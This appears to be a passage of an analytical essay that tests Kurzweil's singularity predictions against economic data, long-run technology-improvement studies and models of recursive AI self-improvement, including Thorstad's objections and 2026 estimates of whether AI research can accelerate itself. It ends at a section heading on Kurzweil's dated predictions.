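Nordhaus wanted his tests to track progress toward a singularity over time, and three of the indicators have moved toward one since he wrote. One is American productivity growth. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose by about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and by about 2% a year from 2019 to 2025. This increase only returns growth to about its 2.1% average since 1947.

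Capital's share has changed more. American workers in the same businesses received an average of about 64% of the income between 1947 and 2000. By the third quarter of 2025 they received less than 54%, the lowest since the series began. The remainder, which includes profits, rent and the return on machines, has risen from 36% to 46%. If it kept rising by ten percentage points every 25 years, it would reach 90% around 2135, which is close to Nordhaus's original estimate.

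This looks surprisingly like his model. With an elasticity of 1.25 and effective capital growing by 10% a year, capital's share would rise from 36% to about 48% in 25 years. But annual growth in output would also rise from 3.6% to 4.8%, and no such acceleration has happened. Capital's share can also rise because large firms gain the power to charge higher prices, or because workers lose bargaining power, and neither makes the economy grow faster. A rising share is therefore poor evidence of a singularity unless productivity accelerates as well.

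Investment in information technology has grown fastest. American firms spent more than 4% of gross domestic product on computers, related equipment and software in the first half of 2025, and the economist Jason Furman calculated that this spending accounted for 92% of the country's growth in those six months. His figure doesn't subtract imports, which supplied much of the equipment. Spending was about the same share of GDP at the peak of the dot-com boom in 2000. That rush of investment ended in a crash, and productivity growth slowed a few years later. Heavy investment shows that firms expect machines to replace or assist a lot of labour. If they are right, output per hour should start growing by well over 3% a year and keep doing so, which it has not done for any long period since 1947.

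## How fast do technologies improve?

Figures for the whole economy can hide rapid progress in a few technologies behind slow progress everywhere else. Kurzweil's law is about technology itself, and he applies it very widely. If it holds generally, most technologies should improve by a larger percentage each year than the year before. Checking this takes measurements spanning many decades, longer than most devices stay in use.

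### Measuring the job instead of the device

The standard IBM punch card, which stored data as holes in stiff paper, had 80 columns in both 1930 and 1960. Someone who measured progress in columns per card would conclude that data storage had not improved, and could not compare cards with the magnetic tape that replaced them.

In *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee avoid this problem by measuring what a technology does for its user. They distinguish three functions (storage, transport and transformation), which for information mean keeping data, sending data and calculating. A measure such as bits per cubic centimetre or calculations per dollar applies to any device that does the job, so the series continues when one device replaces another.

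Data storage gives a rough example. The 80-column card, which IBM introduced in 1928, holds 80 characters in slightly less than three cubic centimetres, or about 29 characters per cubic centimetre. The one-terabyte phone memory cards that went on sale in 2019 hold a trillion characters in about a sixth of a cubic centimetre. Storage density therefore increased about 200 billion times in 91 years. That is nearly 38 doublings, one every 2.4 years, or an improvement of 33% a year.

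Koh and Magee collected as many data points as they could find, because two aren't enough to show whether the rate of improvement was steady. Their 2006 database for information technology has six series, five of which begin in the nineteenth century.

| Function | Performance | Performance for the money | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Bits per unit of volume | Bits per dollar | Punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks |
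| Transport | Bits per second | Bits per second, adjusted for distance and cost | Single, coaxial and optical cables |
| Transformation | Calculations per second | Calculations per second per dollar | Mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits |

Each series contains only records, meaning devices that beat everything before them, so the researchers don't have to track every machine ever sold. As a result, a series can never go down, and a stall at the end doesn't show up until someone sets the next record.

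### Information and energy

In 2008 Koh and Magee applied the same three functions to energy, again with more than a hundred years of data. Information technologies had improved by 19% to 37% a year and energy technologies by 3% to 13%. The information series doubled every two to four years, and the energy series every six to 23 years. Over a century, 3% a year compounds to a 19-fold improvement and 37% a year to a 47-trillion-fold one.

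Koh and Magee thought an exponential best described the improvement in both fields. They found no sudden jumps in capability, even where one device had largely displaced another, and no clear sign of levelling off. These findings are good evidence for Kurzweil's claim that new devices take over before the old ones slow progress. They fit less well with the idea that new technologies bring abrupt breaks, which is interesting because Magee later co-wrote with Devezas the paper on how many singularities are near.

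Koh and Magee attribute the gap between the two fields to physics and design. Machines that handle energy lose some of it, and their efficiency has limits. Information technology is also easier to divide into modules. A company can develop a better memory chip without redesigning the processor, but in a jet engine a hotter combustion chamber affects the turbine blades behind it. Teams make faster progress when they can work independently.

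A battery that improves by 5% a year is improving exponentially, even though its performance takes 14 years to double. Popular books, however, often use "exponential" to mean "fast". *The Second Machine Age*, as quoted in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute), says that batteries haven't improved exponentially because they are chemical devices rather than digital ones. But Koh and Magee found exponential improvement in energy technology too.

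### Faster than exponential?

Koh and Magee estimated one constant rate of improvement for each information series. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) reanalyzed the same data in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* and concluded that the rates had risen over time in all six series.

The two teams disagreed because they made different assumptions. Koh and Magee fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which assumes a constant rate, and treated each record as independent of the others. Records close together in time aren't independent, since a good decade for computers produces several points above the line in a row. Nagy and colleagues allowed for this and replaced the straight line with a more flexible formula:

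y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, α and β set the level and the initial pace, and λ determines the shape of the curve. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an exponential. If λ is positive, growth is slower than exponential. If λ is negative, the curve is a hyperbola whose doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year, and y becomes infinite in the year −(α + 1/λ)/β. In all six series, λ was negative by a statistically significant amount.

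That rules out a constant rate, but other curves also bend upwards. Nagy and colleagues tried two more and compared them using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises each extra parameter.

| Curve | What happens to the doubling time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Stays the same | Significantly worse in all six series |
| Hyperbola | Shrinks steadily to zero | Better than the exponential in all six |
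| Double exponential, Kurzweil's choice | Shrinks but never reaches zero | Worse score than the hyperbola in four of six |
| Two exponentials joined together | Changes once | Better score than the hyperbola in all but bits per second |

The differences among the last three were too small to show which was best. Nagy and colleagues didn't rule out that the double exponential would make the best predictions, even though it came third. They were wary of the two joined exponentials, despite their good scores, because anyone who allows one change in growth rate has no reason to exclude another.

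Each fitted hyperbola implies a singular year, but Nagy and colleagues considered the margins of error "much too large to enable any meaningful timing". For example, if performance now doubles every sixteen months, a hypothetical λ of −0.1 would bring the doubling time to zero in 19 years. With a λ of −0.05 it would take 38 years, and with −0.02 it would take 96. The three curves would look very similar over the next few years, even though their singular years are up to 77 years apart.

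*Singularity as phase transition* uses the same analysis to criticize influential writers, including Yudkowsky, for not taking finite-time singularities seriously, which it says has biased the field towards other scenarios. The criticism is partly reasonable, since the hyperbola did as well as its rivals. But the 2011 paper is more cautious and predicts that any hyperbolic growth will break down before the final date. The limit might be physical or financial. The paper quotes investor Steve Jurvetson's 2004 estimate that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years.

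Nagy and colleagues also suggest a mechanism, in which an innovation needs many separate advances and is complete only when the last one arrives. If F is the probability that all of them have arrived by a given date, the cost is −log F, which is high while F is small and falls to zero as F approaches 1. With enough advances, F takes one of three standard shapes, which produce slower-than-exponential, exponential or hyperbolic growth. The hyperbolic case requires a date by which the last advance is certain to have arrived. It is hard to see why real inventions would have such a deadline, so the mechanism explains the shape of the curve but doesn't make the final date more credible.

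### One acceleration or one change of gear?

The curve made of two joined exponentials deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it describes a different kind of acceleration from Kurzweil's. Under his law, the growth rate rises all the time. With two joined exponentials, it changes only once, from one steady rate to a faster one, which is closer to Hanson's picture of the economy.

For computing, the obvious candidate for the switch is World War II, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. Nordhaus measured computer speeds separately and found "a major break in the trend" around that time. In *transcending moores law* (2009), Jurvetson argues instead that the world wars and the Great Depression made no meaningful difference to the long-term trend, although the companies behind the machines rose and fell. He also warned Nagy and colleagues that people can tell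 any story they like by choosing where to divide a curve. Nagy and colleagues therefore let a computer choose the dividing point, and even then didn't interpret it as a technological revolution.

Kurzweil's newer figures suggest a one-time shift to faster improvement. Doublings took three years each between 1910 and 1950. The 56 doublings between 1939 and 2023 took about 18.6 months each before 2005 and 16 months afterwards. Most of the acceleration over the century came from replacing mechanical calculators, and there has been little since.

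The pace has also varied. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* describes an analysis by Sandberg and Bostrom in which instructions per second per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years, or doubled about every 20 months. Growth slowed in the 1970s and 1980s and then recovered, with a doubling time of about 13 months in the last years they covered. If Kurzweil's figure of sixteen months is right for the period since 2005, growth has slowed again.

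These comparisons are only approximate, because some calculations take more work than others. Sandberg and Bostrom also counted operations on numbers with decimal fractions, which scientific work relies on. By that measure, computing per dollar doubled only about every 28 months. Many recent AI chips reach their highest speeds with short, imprecise numbers, so when a data series switches to those chips, some of the measured gain in speed comes from easier arithmetic.

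### Computing per dollar up to 2026

The table compares the gain in computing per dollar that Kurzweil reported in 2024 with the yearly doubling he described in 2005 and the curve he fitted in 2001. All three start from the same level in 2005. His data stop in 2023, so the first entry for 2026 assumes the sixteen-month pace has continued.

| | Gain from 2005 to 2023 | Gain from 2005 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
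| Kurzweil's 2024 figures | 11,200 times | about 53,000 times |
| Doubling every year | 262,000 times | 2.1 million times |
| Curve fitted in 2001 | 200,000 to 350,000 times | 2 to 4 million times |

By 2023, computing per dollar was 20 to 30 times below the fitted curve, and on these assumptions it is now 40 to 70 times below. The curve reaches a gain of 11,200 times in about 2019, so computing per dollar was only about four years behind in 2023, which would be impressive for most technology forecasts made in 2001. But the gap keeps widening because the doubling time hasn't shrunk as fast as it does on the curve.

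Progress has slowed more clearly in other aspects of computing. Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes per second, stopped growing exponentially in 2004 because of physical limits, though chipmakers kept performance growing by putting several processors on one chip. Kurzweil still wrote in 2005 that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace". According to MIRI, his book showed clock speed rising through 2016 because its graph used the chip industry's projections from 2002.

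Growth in the capacity of main memory chips has slowed in stages. For 20 years, a new chip with four times the capacity of the last arrived every three years, so capacity doubled every 18 months (59% a year). From 1998 it doubled every two years (41% a year), and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once (19% a year). The faster memory that sits next to the processor got cheaper very quickly in the 1980s and more slowly after that.

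A trend can stop for reasons that have nothing to do with technology. The cost per gigabyte of hard drives had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and then stayed fairly flat. Some companies that sold storage had promised low prices, assuming the trend would continue, and they struggled to keep those promises.

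Kurzweil can fairly reply that users care about what they can compute for a dollar, and that this kept improving while clock speed did not. MIRI extended Koh and Magee's series with newer machines and found the same thing. But this reply narrows his claim from every aspect of information technology to some measures of it. It also leaves open what "exponential" means. When the researcher Ilkka Tuomi disputed the exponential trends, Kurzweil answered by comparing two computers. One cost several million dollars in 1967 and ran 250,000 instructions per second, and the other, which he had recently bought for $2,000, ran a billion. The comparison proves enormous progress, which Tuomi hadn't denied, but two machines can't show that the rate of progress was constant, let alone rising.

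### Can anyone forecast from these curves?

Nagy and colleagues admitted in 2011 that a curve fitted to past data may predict badly. A follow-up, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), compared rules for forecasting costs, including a general version of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which they fall by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. The two performed almost equally well because production had usually grown exponentially, and when it does, they give the same forecast.

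Wright's law and Moore's law would make different predictions if production grew more slowly. Suppose each doubling of total production cuts costs by 20% and production doubles every two years. Costs then fall by 20% every two years whichever law is true, so data from a period of steady growth can't show which is right. If production starts doubling only every four years, Wright's law predicts that costs will take four years to fall by 20%, while Moore's law predicts that they will still fall by 20% every two years. Kurzweil's second level of exponential growth depends on rising spending, so he has as much reason as his critics to care which law is right.

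The 2013 paper concludes that technological progress is predictable, but that the error grows faster than the forecasting period. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond developed this point in 2016 by applying a "geometric random walk with drift", a model described in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), to 53 technologies. In the model, a technology improves each year by its usual percentage plus or minus a random amount. Later years don't make up for a bad one, so the errors accumulate and the range of possible costs widens the further ahead the forecast goes. A forecast for twenty years ahead should therefore give a range, but Kurzweil gives a single year, 2045, by extrapolating forty years from 2005 data.

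### Nearly every patented technology

Computers and cables are a small part of technology. To find out how typical they are, Magee and his colleagues looked for a way to estimate rates of improvement without collecting decades of performance data for each technology. They turned to patents, which cite the earlier patents they build on.

An early version estimated rates of improvement from how often later patents cited those in a field and how recent the field's patents were. The World Economic Forum (2015) reported that the estimates for 28 technologies closely matched the rates the team had measured directly. Optical and wireless communications, 3D printing and MRI scanners were among the fastest to improve, while batteries, wind turbines and combustion engines were slower.

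In 2021, Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Magee extended the approach to 97% of the American patent system, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*. They sorted the patents into 1,757 technologies, each defined by what it does and the branch of science it uses, and predicted each one's rate of improvement from how central its patents were in the network of citations. The predictions range from 2% a year, for mechanical treatments that remove hair and wrinkles, to 216% a year, for a type of software that exchanges information across several channels. More than 80% of the predictions are below 25% a year.

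Small differences in the yearly rate become very large over 20 years.

| Improvement per year | Doubling time | After 20 years | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.5 times as good | Slowest patented technology |
| 5% | 14 years | 2.7 times | Within the range for energy |
| 13% | 5.7 years | 12 times | Fastest in energy |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 38 times | Near the slowest in information technology |
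| 25% | 3.1 years | 87 times | Faster than over 80% of patented technologies |
| 40% | 2.1 years | 840 times | Close to Moore's law |
| 68% | 16 months | 33,000 times | Computing per dollar since 2005 |
| 216% | 7 months | 10 billion times | Fastest patented technology |

According to Magee, computer chips improve by 42% a year, and the technologies predicted to improve faster are mostly based on software and algorithms. Their predicted rates are also the hardest to check. Singh points out that hardly anyone has measured performance in software or clinical medicine over the long term, and direct measurements covered only 30 technologies, which account for less than 15% of the patents. The estimates at the slow end of the range are better supported than those at the fast end, where it is hard to say what it would mean for an information system to become ten billion times better in 20 years.

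A large number of patents was not a strong sign of fast improvement, which is some evidence against the idea that more effort reliably brings faster progress. Fields that improve slowly may have harder problems.

The list weights every technology equally, so a wrinkle treatment counts as much as a computer chip. A few fast technologies could matter more than hundreds of slow ones. Still, Kurzweil's best-known chart shows a technology near the fast end of the list, and one picked at random would probably take more than three years to double.

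### When steady parts make a whole that speeds up

Singh, Triulzi and Magee estimated a single rate for each technology, so their results show how widely rates differ but not whether they are rising. The evidence that rates have risen over a century comes from six series, all in information technology. Koh and Magee's equally long energy series showed steady exponential growth, though nobody seems to have applied Nagy and colleagues' more demanding test to them.

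The average performance of a group of technologies can grow faster and faster even if each technology improves at a constant rate, because the fastest ones make up a growing share of the total. Suppose ten technologies all start at a performance of 1, and nine improve by 5% a year while one improves by 40%. Their average performance grows by 8.5% in the first year, but after 20 years it grows by 39% a year, because the fast technology now accounts for nearly all of the total.

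When one product combines two of these technologies, its improvement slows down over time, even though the same two rates made the average speed up. Suppose half the cost of a device is computing, which gets 40% better for the money each year, and the other half is a battery, which gets 5% better. The cost of the device falls by 17% in the first year. After 20 years, the computing is almost free, the battery makes up nearly the whole cost, and the cost falls by only about 5% a year.

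Most of what people use combines parts that improve quickly with parts that improve slowly. A car needs an engine or a battery as well as software, and a hospital needs nurses and drugs as well as scanners. Nordhaus's finding that consumers spend a shrinking share of their money on the fastest-improving goods also suggests that the slow parts limit overall progress. The measurements support Kurzweil's claim that improvement continues over long periods across successive devices, in energy as well as computing. But they show rising rates of improvement only in information technology, and mostly before 2005. For technology as a whole to accelerate, the slow parts would have to speed up too, and a hundred years of energy data show no sign of that.

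## Can AI research speed itself up?

For technology as a whole to accelerate, something would have to do research faster than people do. Under Kurzweil's law, each advance helps to make the next, and in AI research this loop is unusually short because the product can do some of the work of building its successor. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) divides the loop into two parts. AI systems that get better and faster at research enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better systems. Such a loop isn't enough to produce acceleration, though. Better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, yet Moore's law stayed close to a steady exponential for decades.

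### The returns condition

Researchers usually start from a model of invention that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research it does with a given amount of computing, and let L be the amount of research labour:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The value of λ is at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate of δL^λ/A^β, so if the workforce stays the same size, growth slows as A rises.

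If AI systems do all the research, their labour equals the available computing power, C, multiplied by their efficiency, A, so L = CA, and the percentage growth rate becomes δC^λ A^(λ−β). With a fixed stock of chips, growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β. The extra research from doubling the software's efficiency must more than offset the added difficulty of the next advance. Equivalently, the returns parameter, λ/β, must exceed 1. This parameter is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort when growth is steady.

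Suppose λ is 0.6, so that doubling the workforce gets 52% more done. If β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency also makes the next improvement 32% harder, and research goes about 15% faster than before. If β is 0.8, the next improvement is 74% harder, and research goes 13% slower. The table shows both cases over ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| Returns parameter | 1st doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | All ten |
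|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (β = 0.4) | 12 months | 7 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1 (β = 0.6) | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.75 (β = 0.8) | 12 months | 21 months | 42 months | 20 years |

In the first row, the formula goes to infinity after 7.7 years. The last row has no explosion, but the loop still speeds up progress a lot. With the same β and a fixed number of human researchers, the tenth doubling alone would take 147 years.

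This model accounts for the quantity of research labour but not its quality. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing on the tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. Efficiency could explode while people still had to do the remaining tasks.

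### Thorstad's objections

*Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), makes the fullest case that the condition won't hold for long. Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he rejects the claim that self-improvement will then quickly make them orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such a claim is initially so implausible that its defenders need very strong evidence, and he gives four further reasons for doubt.

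**Ideas get harder to find.** In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Developed countries raised spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 even though the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad adds that machines can't escape this, because the problems themselves are hard, whoever works on them.

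Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, and the model already includes this as β. But falling research productivity doesn't show that the returns parameter is below 1. To offset an eighteenfold fall, chipmakers had to increase their research effort eighteenfold, or slightly more than four doublings. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That is roughly five doublings in transistor count for each doubling of effort, far above the threshold of 1. Chip progress didn't explode, because people did most of the research and better chips did not create more engineers. The figure of five may not apply to AI software, but Thorstad's own example shows that an explosion can remain possible even when ideas get much harder to find.

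An algorithm can't run faster than its slowest part allows. If nine tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole runs only ten times faster. Thorstad expects self-improvement to be limited in the same way, since someone still has to mine materials, build factories and supply electricity. This is his strongest objection to an unlimited explosion, because a single bottleneck is enough to prevent one. It is less reassuring about the near future, since research that ran ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into each year.

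**Physical limits.** The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they draw too much power, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These limits apply mainly to hardware, whereas the loop in the model improves software on existing chips. Software must also have a limit, but nobody knows how far present systems are from it.

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues' study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He also notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent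 in fifty years, which few people would believe.

The chess and Go results depend on the choice of scale. Both games measure players' strength in Elo points, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the Elo scale is logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A steady gain in Elo is therefore an exponential gain in the odds of winning, and neither scale is obviously the right one. Ord's point doesn't help with weather forecasts. The returns condition avoids the problem because it concerns how much AI research gets done, which matters more here than whether one machine is twice as intelligent as another.

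Thorstad is more successful against two defences of the intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers always build proportionately more intelligent machines, and gave Alan Turing as his example. Chalmers thought Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

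Bostrom says the rate at which AI improves equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it, which is the returns condition in words. He expects the difficulty to stay low, partly because engineers could quickly improve the first computer emulation of a human brain. Thorstad accepts that the first improvements might be quick, but sees no reason to expect that pace to continue through many rounds.

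### The reply

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini respond to critics like Thorstad. They first distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one that needs less extreme growth, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. This answers several of Thorstad's objections, since a burst of progress that stopped well short of infinity could still leave people with little time to react. It also concedes something to Thorstad, who attacked the strong version.

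They then defend the strong version with data on how fast software has improved as research effort grew. These estimates, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, depend on the method used. For linear programming, a standard technique for making the best use of limited resources, a simple calculation puts the returns parameter at 1.51, while a more elaborate statistical model puts it at about 1.08. In a second field the two methods give 1.66 and 1.58. All four numbers are above 1, but they imply different amounts of acceleration. With λ at 0.6, a parameter of 1.51 makes each doubling take 87% as long as the one before. At 1.08 each takes 97% as long, and even a small bottleneck could cancel the acceleration.

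The estimates also describe work by human researchers. To apply them to AI, Davidson and Kirk-Giannini assume that doubling effective computing doubles the number of researchers. A reader of their draft objected that each new human researcher brings different ideas and training, whereas copies of an AI system are identical. Kirk-Giannini answered with an imaginary researcher called Ava. A company that copies her gets another excellent engineer each time, instead of having to hire weaker and weaker candidates. Copies can also retrain and work on different problems. The reader agreed that a couple of extra Avas would help, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots and suffer from groupthink. Both effects are real, and which is larger probably depends on the number of copies. Ten Avas may well be better than Ava and nine ordinary recruits, but nobody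 has data on how well a million copies would work together.

### Each round takes time

A returns parameter above 1 produces a singularity only if improvement is continuous. In practice, developers have to train each new model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of each improvement cycle the generation time, and shows that it matters more than the size of each improvement.

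If every generation takes six months, only a finite number of generations can have passed by any given date. Each made a finite improvement, so the total is finite too, however large the improvements were. A singularity requires infinitely many generations before some date, so the generation time must fall towards zero fast enough to fit them all in. The table gives some of Ord's cases, where A is the system's ability.

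| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| Continuous improvement, dA/dt = kA | Exponential |
| Continuous improvement, dA/dt = kA log A | Double exponential |
| Continuous improvement, dA/dt = kA^1.001 | Singularity |
| Fixed generation time, each generation adds A² | Double exponential |
| Generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … of a year, and each multiplies A by 2^A | Extremely fast, but no singularity |
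| Generations take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 … of a year, and each adds only 1 | Singularity after one year |

The last two rows show that the size of the improvements matters little. This doesn't show up in continuous models because they assume every gain is available immediately.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a simple case in 1985. If machines take over the work behind Moore's law and the first doubling of their speed takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on, until their speed becomes infinite after four years, which is a singularity. If no doubling can take less than a month, there is no singularity, but few people living through the fifth year would notice the difference. The machines would be 64 times as fast after four years and more than 260,000 times as fast a year later.

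Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. Some loops can take seconds, such as when an AI system rewrites the software that organises its own work, but they improve only a small part of the system and soon run out of things to improve. Better training methods take months, and a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that growth would first accelerate as machines replaced people, then settle into a faster exponential once the generation time stopped shrinking, and finally level off.

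*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research, but it models several organisations at once. If they learn from one another's improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even if no single company is. The threshold for this needn't coincide with any particular level of AI ability, so the arrival of human-level AI wouldn't by itself show that the field had crossed it.

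A few years of measurements can't show whether growth will reach a singularity, because that depends on the curve's whole future course. Monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and then 30% would look like the start of a singularity, but if the pattern continued, growth would be finite on every date. Growth that looks weak now could also strengthen later.

### Measuring the loop in 2026

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the loop would currently speed up AI progress if the number of people and chips stopped growing, a question that data can help to answer. Tom Cunningham works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The paper measures AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score.

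The calculation multiplies three numbers, and the product must exceed 1:

- **Returns to research: about 1.** The efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort that goes into improving them have both roughly tripled each year.
- **The effect of efficiency on ability: about 6.5.** This figure implies that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index.
- **The effect of ability on research effort: unknown.** This is how much more research gets done when the available AI improves by one point.

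The product exceeds 1 only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude then gained 16 points, and Anthropic staff later reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency increases research effort by slightly less than half, but it would have to double research effort to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop can't yet sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

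The 15% threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates differ. The table repeats the calculation with other estimates listed in the paper, again with research effort tripling each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times, the paper's choice | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

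The reported 9% would already be enough under the highest estimate, which Anson Ho published in February 2026, but that doesn't mean a takeoff has begun. Research effort has probably been growing faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues also consider the fourfold productivity gain very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would come to only 4% per point. Faster engineers don't speed up everything, because research also needs computing for experiments. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that OpenAI used only a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models.

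Another method in the paper makes the threshold look harder to reach. Older estimates suggest that one extra point of ability is worth as much as having 15% to 30% more AI researchers. How much they add to total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent running them, which nobody outside the companies knows. Reaching the threshold would require spending more than half the budget on them if the 30% estimate is right, and even the whole budget would fall just short if the 15% estimate is right.

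Most of the evidence that the loop is strengthening comes from the companies that sell the models, or from people judging their own work.

| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from Claude at Anthropic | About 4 times | Anthropic's staff, about themselves |
| Productivity gain from AI among technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | METR, from workers' own estimates |
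| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as many lines in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Research decisions on which Claude did better than people | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models | Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing that runs internal coding | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic, with its own models as judges |

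All of these figures measure what goes into research, not how fast AI improves. More lines of code may bring little progress, and a hundredfold rise can start from almost nothing. The last row, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, measures the share of work that Claude leads, and a rise in that share doesn't show that the work as a whole got faster.

Epoch AI's index is a better guide to the results. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the best score had risen 14 points a year since September 2024, close to its earlier estimate of about 15. If feedback from AI research were already causing a strong acceleration, the yearly gain should be growing. Even the steady rise doesn't show that the feedback can sustain itself, because companies have been adding people and computing power very quickly throughout. Epoch estimates that the computing power used for training has grown by a factor of four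 to five each year since 2010.

The strongest reason to expect a change is that each extra point probably has a larger effect than the last. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since neither of the early models was much use to them. But automated research may also make the easy improvements first. If software already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency, research can at most double that efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves some parts of the process until the other parts limit progress.

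The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, thinks the need for new ideas will limit how much AI research can speed itself up. He accepts that some systems already improve themselves. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software, and AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. But people set the goals in each case, and he doubts that optimising for a given goal could have led from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. This is a serious objection to Kurzweil's argument, which requires a new paradigm every time an old one runs out. It is less serious for an explosion in software efficiency, which could get far through ordinary improvements if the returns are high enough.

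### An explosion without a merger

An intelligence explosion of this kind would be a different event from Kurzweil's merger of people and machines. AI research could speed itself up entirely inside data centres, without brain implants or nanobots, and most people would notice only the results.

Cunningham and colleagues think progress would probably accelerate first in tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. AI could then become extremely good at improving algorithms while medicine and the rest of the economy changed slowly. Kurzweil's merger of humans with AI depends on those slower fields, because engineers would have to design devices for the brain, test them on patients and persuade healthy people to use them.

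A new generation of AI models takes months, while a new generation of medical implants takes years, much of it spent waiting to see what happens to the patients. If the software loop passed the threshold, machines might go through many generations before people could connect to the first of them. Kurzweil expects people to keep up by merging with the machines, but a fast software explosion would leave them very little time to do so.

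## How Kurzweil's dated predictions have fared

Kurzweil has published dated predictions since the 1980s, and many of the dates have passed. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, so readers can now check its predictions for 2009 and 2019.

### From 94% to 24%

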